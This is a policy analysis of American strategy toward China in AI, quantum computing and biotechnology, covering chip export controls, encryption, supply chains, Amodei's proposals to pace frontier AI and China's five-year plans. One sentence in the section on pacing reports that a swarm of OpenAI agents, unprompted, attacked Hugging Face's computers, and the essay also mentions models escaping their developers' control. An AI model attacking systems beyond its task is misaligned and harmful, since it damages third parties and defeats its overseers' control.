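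But the argument depends on the worst surprises coming from abroad. An American laboratory at the frontier may create the danger by building a model that escapes its control or that spies steal. If spies stole it, American research would have helped a rival reach the feared capability sooner. A country close behind the leader could also get much of the warning by watching foreign frontier projects carefully, and the Action Plan calls for more intelligence on them. Leading gives earlier warning than watching does, but it also brings the dangerous capability into existence sooner.

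Backups can protect a country even if it gets no warning of a threat, and it does not need to lead the world in any technology to keep them. The White House gives the example of American nuclear forces, which consist of submarines, land-based missiles and bombers. An enemy that learned to find every submarine would still face the missiles and bombers. Officials want to apply the same principle to other critical systems by keeping copies in different places, holding reserves, or doing one job with several technologies that do not share a weakness.

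The White House also endorses agreements not to compete, or "cooperative mutual restraint," where they would deny competitors a strategic advantage and save American resources for higher priorities. It adds a third precedent to the bans on biological and chemical weapons: the agreement to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. The United States would stay ready to respond if others broke an agreement. Agencies are to keep reassessing where the country should compete for an advantage, where it should deny one to its adversaries, and where restraint would serve it better.

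A rough calculation shows why even the favourite in a race might agree to call it off. Suppose the United States has a 70 per cent chance of getting a new weapon before its rival. Coming first is worth 10 to the United States, coming second is worth −40, and competing means losing 5 either way. The expected value of competing is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 − 5, or −10. Now suppose both sides agree to a ban, the rival has a 20 per cent chance of cheating successfully, and American readiness halves the damage to 20. The expected value of the ban is −0.2 × 20, or −4, which is better than competing. If coming first were worth 40, however, competing would be worth 11 and the ban would look like a mistake. The result depends on how much officials value winning and whether they can detect cheating. The calculation also leaves out harm from the technology itself, which would make coming first less attractive.

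This kind of restraint is compatible with refusing to halt progress, because a ban on biological weapons leaves biologists free to study disease. Some uses of AI can also be restricted without holding back the technology. NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but it wanted the United States to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Such a commitment would not slow any AI laboratory. A limit on how capable a model may become is harder to reconcile with refusing to halt progress, because it would restrain the technology and not just one use of it. The White House's precedents all concern weapons, so they give little guidance on whether it would ever accept such a limit.

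### Independence from a rival's supply chains

A country that buys an essential part from a rival gives the rival a way to hurt it. The 2025 National Security Strategy traces this concern to Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, and says the United States must never depend on "any outside power" for core components of its defence or economy. The 2026 strategy is more practical and, where American production falls short, accepts suppliers in trusted partner countries.

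Schmidt and Work used chips to make the case for American leadership. In 2021 a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles from China, produced the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They pointed out that a recent shortage of ordinary chips had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion, and that a deliberate blockade would cost far more. They suggested spending perhaps $35 billion to revive chipmaking in the United States.

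NSCAI turned this into two goals. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to have several sources of advanced chips on its own soil. A country could achieve either goal without the other. Leading the world in chip design would be of little help to the United States if a blockade cut off the only factory that could make those chips. Older chips made in Arizona might then be more useful than better ones made in Taiwan.

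This argument assumes that a hostile government could cut off supply before the buyer found a substitute. Where that is true, the remedy is a second supplier, a stockpile or a different design. Any of these may be expensive, but none requires the United States to be the best in the world. The argument is therefore a strong case against dependence but a fairly weak one for leadership. Other governments can also use it to justify buying less from the United States.

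### Control of standards

According to the introduction on the White House's *AI Action Plan* website, "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain economic and security benefits from doing so. An ecosystem here means the companies, software, chips and customers that depend on one another. The National Security Strategy ranks the global spread of American technology and standards, especially in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, among the country's core vital interests.

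A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets different companies' products work together or lets buyers compare them. Suppose governments need a common way for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to prove whom they act for. If governments choose a format that American companies already use, those companies can sell their products immediately, while their competitors have to redesign theirs. A standard can also affect security. A format that makes it easy to trace an agent to its owner will help police everywhere investigate fraud, but it will also help governments track dissidents.

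The White House complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wants American diplomats and experts to take part more actively in the organizations that write such standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, has joined this effort. It writes of a "battle for global leadership" in the listed technologies but also promises to keep the American approach to standards voluntary and led by industry.

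A large ecosystem helps in setting standards, since a specification that millions already use is hard to displace. But it does not guarantee control of the standard, because experts from many countries argue over specifications in committees. The best technology may also fail to attract the largest ecosystem if buyers prefer a cheap product that they can adapt. The Action Plan says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could become global standards in some areas of business and research. By that reasoning, the United States might build the most capable model and still see a rival's more convenient one become the standard.

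### The values in the technology

Schmidt and Work called the contest with China "a values competition". They described the Chinese government's use of AI for repression and surveillance as a chilling precedent for anyone who cherishes individual liberty, and wanted democracies to build privacy protections into AI. NSCAI accepted that this also required the American government to use AI lawfully, give people harmed by that use a way to seek redress, and give independent overseers better tools.

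This is the argument most likely to persuade people outside the United States, who gain nothing from American power as such. A model that blocks discussion of a massacre, or that reports its users to the police, does harm wherever people use it. If nearly everyone comes to rely on a few models for news, schooling and advice, it matters whether their makers are accountable to courts and a free press.

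The argument succeeds only if developers' values survive in the products that other people use and the leading country's values stay good. Open-weight models weaken the first condition, because anyone with the skill and equipment can retrain them to behave differently. American politics since 2021 has strained the second. NSCAI wanted a task force and a round-the-clock operations centre to counter digital disinformation, whereas under the Action Plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its guidelines on AI risk. Both sets of officials claimed to be defending freedom. A foreign government that adopts American AI for its values is in practice relying on the values of whichever administration comes next.

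Researchers could test part of the claim by putting the same politically awkward questions to Chinese and American models and publishing both sets of answers. The White House has already asked government researchers to examine Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's positions. Extending that work to American models would give buyers evidence of how particular models behave, which they cannot get from knowing a developer's nationality.

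### Quantum computers and secret messages

Quantum technology uses the behaviour of very small objects to compute, measure or communicate. Its best-known security threat is to public-key encryption, which lets two strangers exchange secrets over an open line. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second, private key to unlock it.

In RSA, a widely used system, the receiver chooses two large prime numbers and publishes their product, *N*. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out the private key. A computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but nobody knows how to recover them from an *N* of about 600 digits with an ordinary computer in any useful time.

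The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could recover a number's two prime factors by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one first chooses a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with it is 5, which are the two primes. Some starting numbers fail at this step, and one then tries another.

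For a 600-digit *N*, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to trace. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, so it can work on a vast number of powers together. A measurement gives only one result, so Shor's method makes most of the unhelpful results cancel each other. The measurement then probably gives a number from which an ordinary computer can work out the pattern's length. A similar method would break elliptic-curve encryption, another common system.

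No publicly known quantum computer can break RSA keys of the size used in practice, but estimates of what it would take have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå, a Swedish researcher, estimated that breaking a standard RSA key would take about 20 million imperfect qubits. By 2025 Gidney had lowered his estimate to under a million.

An intelligence service can copy encrypted traffic today, store it cheaply and read it years later, once it has a quantum computer that can break the encryption. To judge whether an organization should worry, the cryptographer Michele Mosca suggested adding the years its information must stay secret to the years it needs to change its encryption. If the sum exceeds the time until someone builds such a computer, some secrets will come out too early. For example, if an agency must hide its informants' names for 25 years and needs 7 years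 to replace its systems, a message sent at the end of the changeover must stay secret until year 32. A rival that has the computer in year 15 can read that message 17 years too soon.

New encryption would protect American secrets from a Chinese quantum computer. Building a quantum computer first could let the United States read Chinese secrets, but it would not stop China from later building one and reading American secrets. In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published three federal standards for "post-quantum" encryption and digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The algorithms run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve efficiently, though nobody has proved this. In 2022 two researchers took about an hour on an ordinary computer to break another algorithm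 that was then under consideration. Organizations therefore need to be able to replace an algorithm quickly if it fails.

The new quantum-resistant encryption standards are public, so a bank in Brazil can use them as easily as the Pentagon can. A country with no quantum computer can protect its future messages if it adopts the standards in time, though it can't protect messages that a spy has already copied. The urgent task for a defender is to replace its old encryption quickly, and the country that finishes first will be safest no matter who builds the quantum computer.

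The history of these standards also complicates the claim that the biggest ecosystem sets the rules. The American institute began an open competition in 2016 and invited cryptographers everywhere to submit designs and attack one another's. Many of the designers of the winning method for exchanging keys worked in Europe. Other countries had reason to trust the result because foreign experts had designed much of it and tried to break it in public. The United States gained influence by running a fair process, and it might lose that influence if other governments came to see its standards as tools for beating its rivals.

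The case for leadership is stronger for attack and for sensing. A state that secretly built the first code-breaking quantum computer could read years of stored foreign messages, and its targets might not find out. Quantum sensors could help aircraft navigate when an enemy jams satellite signals, and better detectors might one day make submarines easier to find. Since American deterrence depends heavily on hidden submarines, the White House has good reason to want the United States to develop such a sensor first. However, its 2026 strategy describes the specific security uses of quantum information technology as still on the horizon. The strategy lists post-quantum encryption under cyber security, where agencies can act today.

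### Biotechnology

Biotechnology uses living things, or parts of them, to make products such as medicines, crops, fuels and materials. Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to review the field, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). The National Law Review reports that the commissioners held more than 1,800 consultations and studied classified material.

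*Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, published by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in April 2025, said that the United States was falling behind in key areas and "must win the biotechnology race". According to CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, China had made the field a strategic priority for 20 years, and the commission gave the United States about three years, until 2028, to act before it risked a setback from which it might never recover. The deadline is a judgement about momentum, and the commissioners could not know that a country which lost ground in 2028 would be unable to regain it in 2035.

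The Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) supported the commission's 49 recommendations. The commission proposed a National Biotechnology Coordination Office to bring together work that many departments now do separately. It also asked for at least $15 billion over five years, help for companies moving from the laboratory to the factory, more use of biotechnology in defence, a larger skilled workforce and closer work with allies. The recommendations were meant both to help the United States advance faster than China and to slow China's progress.

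American policy has not always been consistent with this diagnosis. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) noted that the commissioners had finished their work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in biomedical research funding to elite universities and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Those decisions could weaken American biotechnology whatever China does. They also show a weakness of describing the competition as a race, which encourages officials to watch the competitor when some of the damage comes from domestic policy.

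The supply-chain argument also applies to biotechnology. Many American drug developers hire other companies to make ingredients, run tests or manufacture finished products, and Chinese companies do a good deal of this work. Chinese export restrictions during a crisis could leave American hospitals without treatments. Genetic data is a separate worry because a foreign company that sequences patients' DNA may keep information about them for life. The White House has included genomic records in a programme that limits foreign adversaries' access to Americans' sensitive data.

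Congress responded in December 2025 by adding the BIOSECURE provisions to the annual defence authorization law. They bar federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from "companies of concern". Agencies also may not hire a contractor that would use those products on government work, or let grant recipients buy them with federal money. An earlier bill had named five companies, including the gene-sequencing group BGI and the contract manufacturer WuXi AppTec. The final version instead gives the White House budget office a year to publish a list, and allows a five-year transition for some existing contracts. A company that does no federal business may still buy from a listed supplier.

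A long transition away from Chinese manufacturers makes sense, because an abrupt ban could cause the shortages that lawmakers want to prevent. In a 2024 survey by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, 79 per cent of responding members had at least one contract with a Chinese-owned or China-based manufacturer, and they estimated that switching could take up to eight years. Moving production of a biological drug is slow because small changes in how cells grow can alter the product, and regulators have to check it again.

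Other parts of the race argument fit biotechnology less well. A cancer drug invented in Shanghai works as well on a patient in Ohio, so slowing Chinese medical research may harm Americans too. A Chinese company may take sales from an American one, but people in one country can become healthier without making anyone else less healthy. The commissioners had better reasons to want American factories and secure data than to treat all Chinese progress as a loss.

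The most serious danger is an engineered pathogen, a virus or bacterium altered to spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. A state might develop one as a weapon, and AI could give smaller groups some of the knowledge they lack. A lead in biology offers protection, since a country that detects an outbreak early and makes vaccines quickly will save lives. In its 2026 strategy, the White House wants AI to help detect and identify new agents, and it also wants better arrangements for getting treatments to patients. Visible preparations may also discourage a state from attacking by reducing what it could hope to gain.

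Much of the prevention takes place earlier, when somebody orders DNA. Laboratories commonly buy made-to-order genetic material from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The Action Plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use companies that screen, and would enforce the requirement rather than rely on voluntary promises. It also proposes that companies share information on suspicious customers, so that someone refused by one supplier cannot simply go to another. But a determined buyer could order from abroad, and a pathogen released anywhere could reach the United States, so the White House wants to work with allies to get other countries to adopt screening. Even if American biology were far ahead, there would be a large gap in that protection if Chinese suppliers did not take part.

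Leading in biotechnology can add to the risk. To prepare for a modified virus, scientists may want to make one and study it, which could lead to an accident or give others a method to copy. A foreign government that learned of the work might doubt that it was defensive and start its own.

### What winning would mean

"Leading" refers to quite different achievements in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, and a country that does not come first keeps different kinds of protection in each.

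| Technology | What "winning" could mean | What a country can secure without coming first |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Building the most capable models, fielding them before rivals do, and having other countries adopt American products and standards | Well-tested models for particular jobs, and chips from more than one trusted source |
| Quantum technology | Building the first code-breaking computer or a sensor that exposes hidden forces; for defenders, replacing old encryption before such a computer exists | Protection for future messages, through public encryption standards |
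| Biotechnology | Inventing and manufacturing products at scale without relying on a rival, and stopping outbreaks quickly | Access to medicines invented elsewhere, second suppliers, and safeguards shared with other countries |

Officials could reflect these differences in the more detailed plans the 2026 strategy promises for each listed technology, since the White House has told the drafters to allow for rivals' moves and countermoves. A quantum plan written that way would put replacing old encryption ahead of racing to build a code-breaking machine, because a rival's best move is to copy encrypted traffic for later decryption, and it can already do that. In a biotechnology plan, officials would have to consider whether cutting off a Chinese supplier would also remove a reason for that supplier to screen its orders.

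## Two ways to stay ahead: withholding chips or exporting American AI

Americans who want their country to lead in AI disagree about the goal. Some think it is to build very powerful AI before anyone else, so they want to keep advanced chips away from China. Others want the world to run on American chips and models, so they want to sell both as widely as possible. The two groups disagree about sales to China, and about how many conditions to impose on countries like Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where Chinese companies might gain access to the chips. Hardly anyone in either group objects to selling chips to Japan or Britain.

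### Being first, and spending the lead on safety

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips working together. Only a few companies in the United States and allied countries can make the best chips or the machines that produce them, so chips are much easier to withhold than ideas or engineers. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up in AI.

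Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into an argument about safety in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make years of progress in a year or less, and he thought the hardest safety problems would arise during that time. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced then, neither would dare to stop and fix a problem. An American project with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, holding back its next model until researchers had learned to control the current one. He also wanted much tighter security at American laboratories, because a spy who stole a finished model would immediately eliminate the lead.

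Suppose an American developer could build a dangerously capable model by January 2028 and its Chinese rival could do so by January 2029. With this 12-month lead, the American company could spend eight months on extra tests and repairs and still finish four months ahead, in September 2028. It could spend up to 12 months on that work before the rival caught up. With a one-month lead, it would have only one month. Export controls that delayed the rival by another six months would raise the limit from 12 months to 18, which is why people who hold this view count chip controls as a safety policy.

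Amodei has argued along similar lines since at least October 2024, when he proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better by accepting the same terms than by competing. The entente would therefore export a good deal of American AI to reward countries for joining.

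In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at lower cost, and many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed. Amodei replied that the controls had become even more important. The next month he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety.

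In September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to use its lead to train models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked to, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then having developers in democracies agree on standards and limits, and then seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.

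In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. The two halves of his plan, slowing AI development and restricting China's access to chips, depend on each other. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objected that he was asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

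Those two requests are consistent, but Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and most estimates put the American lead at only six or seven months. By his own rule, the United States therefore cannot slow down by as much as he would like unless it first widens its lead or China agrees to slow down too.

### Why a lead may go unspent

A developer with a 12-month lead can use all of it to build a still more capable model or win customers, and spend none of it on safety. Aschenbrenner's argument also concerns a country's lead, but companies decide whether to slow down. If one American company is 12 months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory and another is 11 months ahead, the first can spend only one month on safety before its American competitor catches up. To use the other 11 months for safety, the two companies would have to slow down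 together. Amodei accepts that some agreements of this kind are legally difficult and would need government support.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that companies will restrain themselves at all. He notes that Amodei's worries have led him to call for a slowdown but not to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, a power that evaluators invited by a company lack.

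Two months later, Amodei (2026) partly met this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and regulate the pace of frontier development. He also repeated that the United States should maintain its export controls while it talks to China. A law like this would require the leading company to use its lead for safety. Until Congress passes one, the argument that a lead makes AI safer depends on that company choosing to do so.

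Bauschard raises a different problem, which is that a wide American lead might make Beijing think it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Chinese leaders could move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. In that case, a larger lead could leave less time for safety work. The risk is hard to estimate, but it grows with the size of the lead, so advocates of a commanding lead have particular reason to take it seriously.

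### The case for selling widely

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until 2026, measured success by market share. In his view, the United States will have won if most of the world is using American chips and models in a few years, and lost if it is using Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models. He and others call the whole set of products the American "stack": chips, the software for programming them, data centres, models and the applications built on top.

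This argument relies on the difficulty of switching to another company's chips. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, supplies them with a programming system called CUDA that engineers have used for almost 20 years. A company with years of code written for CUDA would have to rewrite and retest much of it to move to Huawei's chips, so each sale makes the next one more likely. Revenue from those sales funds better chips. Nvidia used the same reasoning against Biden's restrictions on sales to third countries. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes an Nvidia vice president as saying that America wins "by sharing our technologies with the world".

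Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, went further, arguing that the controls had helped China's chip industry. When a Chinese company can't buy from Nvidia, it orders from Huawei. Huawei gains revenue and learns from its customers' complaints, and Chinese programmers start to write for Huawei's software instead of CUDA. After a few years Huawei has a better product that it can also sell to buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. On this view, the United States gives up a market and creates a competitor in exchange for a short delay.

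Chinese policy is consistent with part of this account. Chan told a House committee that China was trying to build nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain at home while facing American export controls. But Beijing set targets for chip self-sufficiency years before the United States restricted chip sales, so the controls cannot be the only cause of this effort.

In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra challenged people who want to keep China "addicted" to American technology to name one sector where that had worked. The usual pattern, he said, is that Chinese companies buy a product until they can make it, push out the American supplier, and then use subsidies to win its customers in other countries. If Chinese companies are going to replace Nvidia whatever Washington does, selling to them gives Nvidia a few more years of revenue and Chinese laboratories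 a few more years of better chips.

Lost revenue is also a weaker argument while chips are scarce. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that Amazon does not expect to have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next. If Nvidia cannot sell a chip to China, someone else will buy it, usually an American company. Scarcity does not weaken the argument about software habits, because a Chinese programmer who learns Huawei's tools may never come back to CUDA.

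80,000 Hours also points out an inconsistency in Sacks's position. He said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", yet he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. If he is right about the lead, it seems odd to sell a rival the chips it most needs to catch up. Sacks could answer that a technical lead of a few months matters less than market share, but then delaying a model's release by a few months for safety tests should not worry him much either.

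Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia profits from the sales it defends, and Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, took a position in between. It recommended both enforcing the controls more strictly and investing in American AI projects overseas. It wanted to attract other countries with useful applications so that they would feel less need to build their own frontier computing. It also supported secure data centres in the Gulf, as long as safeguards kept the host countries from overtaking the United States in compute.

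### From the 2022 controls to the 2026 data-centre rule

American policy has moved between the two views. On 7 October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. One limit was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections but nearly the same computing power. A year later BIS replaced that limit with one on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, officials also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop buyers from passing chips on to China. In December 2024 BIS banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need.

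The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared it to wartime rationing. Close allies would get American chips almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia would get none. Dozens of countries in the middle, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would face national caps on computing power. The rule would also have controlled exports of some models' weights (their trained parameters). It suited people who wanted to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia and its supporters thought it gave friendly customers a reason to look for another supplier. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

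Trump then relaxed the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The government approved sales in January 2026. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. According to 80,000 Hours, however, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying, to protect its own chip industry, and reported sales were still minimal in July.

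The H200 episode is the closest thing to a test of Huang's argument, and it supports only half of it. Beijing evidently agreed with him that American chips would take business from Chinese manufacturers. But it prevented that with an instruction to buyers, so Washington's permission to sell did not keep Chinese companies on American technology. Chinese firms still wanted compute. They bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are made for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits, and they rented better chips abroad.

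Renting chips was legal because the controls covered their sale but not their remote use. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips, according to 80,000 Hours. They carried the training data in suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the finished model. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the controls, estimated that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

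On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. Under the rule's main test, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company with a Chinese parent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the number of operations a chip performs each second by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. If the servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, as is common, the engineers were using about 2,400, more than three times the new limit.

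The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt in those five countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and systems that recommend products or videos don't count. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), officials will judge applications for such data centres case by case, so the effect on China will depend on how many they approve.

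The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company might stay below it by renting 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. This would work well for answering customers' questions with a finished model, but poorly for training a large one, because the chips must work together during training.

The rule also helped people who want to sell widely, by formally cancelling the Diffusion Rule and its national caps. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this also ended the control on model weights. That should trouble anyone whose main concern is being first, since a copy of a frontier model's weights would give a rival much of what the chip controls are meant to delay.

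### How far the controls have slowed China

The best evidence for the controls concerns hardware. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, according to figures published by the Hudson Institute. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Memory seems to be a bottleneck, because Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips this year and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. Enforcement also matters. After American pressure led Malaysia to require permits for AI chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

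It is less clear how much of this the controls caused. Chinese chipmakers were well behind in 2022, and the Dutch company ASML had been barred from selling them its most advanced machines since 2019. China's six leading AI companies also earn, together, about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they could not have bought as many chips as the Americans even in an open market. Several of the estimates come from groups that favour strict controls.

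China's models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to that, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. The same article draws on work by the Institute for Progress to explain why the gap is so small. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the Americans should lead by about 13 months. Chinese developers make up about half of that through distillation, which means asking a stronger model millions of questions and training their own model to imitate its answers.

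These figures give a rough estimate of how many months of lead extra compute provides. Each step up in capability requires multiplying compute, so the lead depends on how many doublings separate the two sides' compute. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds 13 ÷ 4, or about 3¼, months. If lifting the controls let Chinese laboratories quadruple their compute, they would gain about six and a half months. If American laboratories gave up half their compute to slow down, they would lose only about three and a quarter months of their lead.

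The November rule looks modest on this measure. If it cut off every rented chip, and rented chips made up a quarter of the Chinese laboratories' compute, the American advantage would rise from 16 times to about 21 times, adding a little over a month to the lead. Ending distillation would add about six and a half months. The exact figures are unreliable because the calculation assumes that past trends continue, and the Institute for Progress had little evidence from which to estimate the effect of distillation. But the difference is large enough that ending distillation would still add more time than the rule even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

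A shortage of chips may also have made Chinese laboratories more inventive. Chan told Congress that they have had to look for improvements in algorithms and engineering to compensate. ChinaTalk doubts that this gives them an overall advantage, since American laboratories can run more experiments and copy any Chinese method that becomes public.

Companies can act against distillation without a change in export law. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through overseas accounts. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, a rival can learn programming skills from the code and actions it produces.

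Releasing models later would also leave Chinese laboratories less to copy. In ChinaTalk's example, American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months of safety tests. Chinese laboratories would then lose about six months of new material to learn from, so the real gap between the two countries might stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could no longer follow American work at all. Even that lead would cover only the shorter end of the "year or two" that Amodei wants for safety.

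## The case for self-reliance in China, Europe and Britain

A government that does not expect to overtake other countries in AI may still want its own chips and models, because it fears that a foreign supplier, or that supplier's government, will one day cut off its access or read its data.

Suppose a country can import chips for 100 or get the same computing power from domestic chips for 150, and that losing the imports would cost its economy 500. Paying the extra 50 makes sense once the government puts the chance of a cut-off above 10 per cent. Washington has already restricted China's access to the best American chips, so Beijing no longer has to guess about those. A European ministry that puts the chance at 2 per cent should not pay the extra 50, but it might well pay 5 for a second foreign supplier. Much of the difference between Chinese and European policy comes from how likely each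 side thinks a cut-off is.

### China's plans from 2017 to 2026

In its AI development plan of July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. It wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats China's later AI policies as a continuation of that plan, but the emphasis has moved from inventing AI towards using it.

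The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI+, directs every province and ministry to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Examples include crop-breeding software, factory robots and health assistants. The targets for adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices are more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan also calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and in the technology for very large computing clusters, and lists "security and controllability" among its principles.

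In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy to 2030. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that it is the first such plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips, though China has had high-technology ambitions for decades. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, includes a part on "high-level technology self-reliance and self-strengthening". The planners complain of "hegemony and power politics" abroad and want China to secure the initiative in "fierce international competition". Their stated goal is a "leading or co-leading position globally in more fields", which is less ambitious than the American promise of dominance.

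China's planners promise "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in six kinds of technology: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) translates the phrase as "extraordinary measures" and connects it with China's bid to lead in AI and quantum technology. But the plan applies the phrase to the six technologies, most of which China has had to buy from abroad, and lists AI and quantum technology in the next section, under long-term "strategic frontiers". The plan's most urgent language is therefore about closing gaps in supply.

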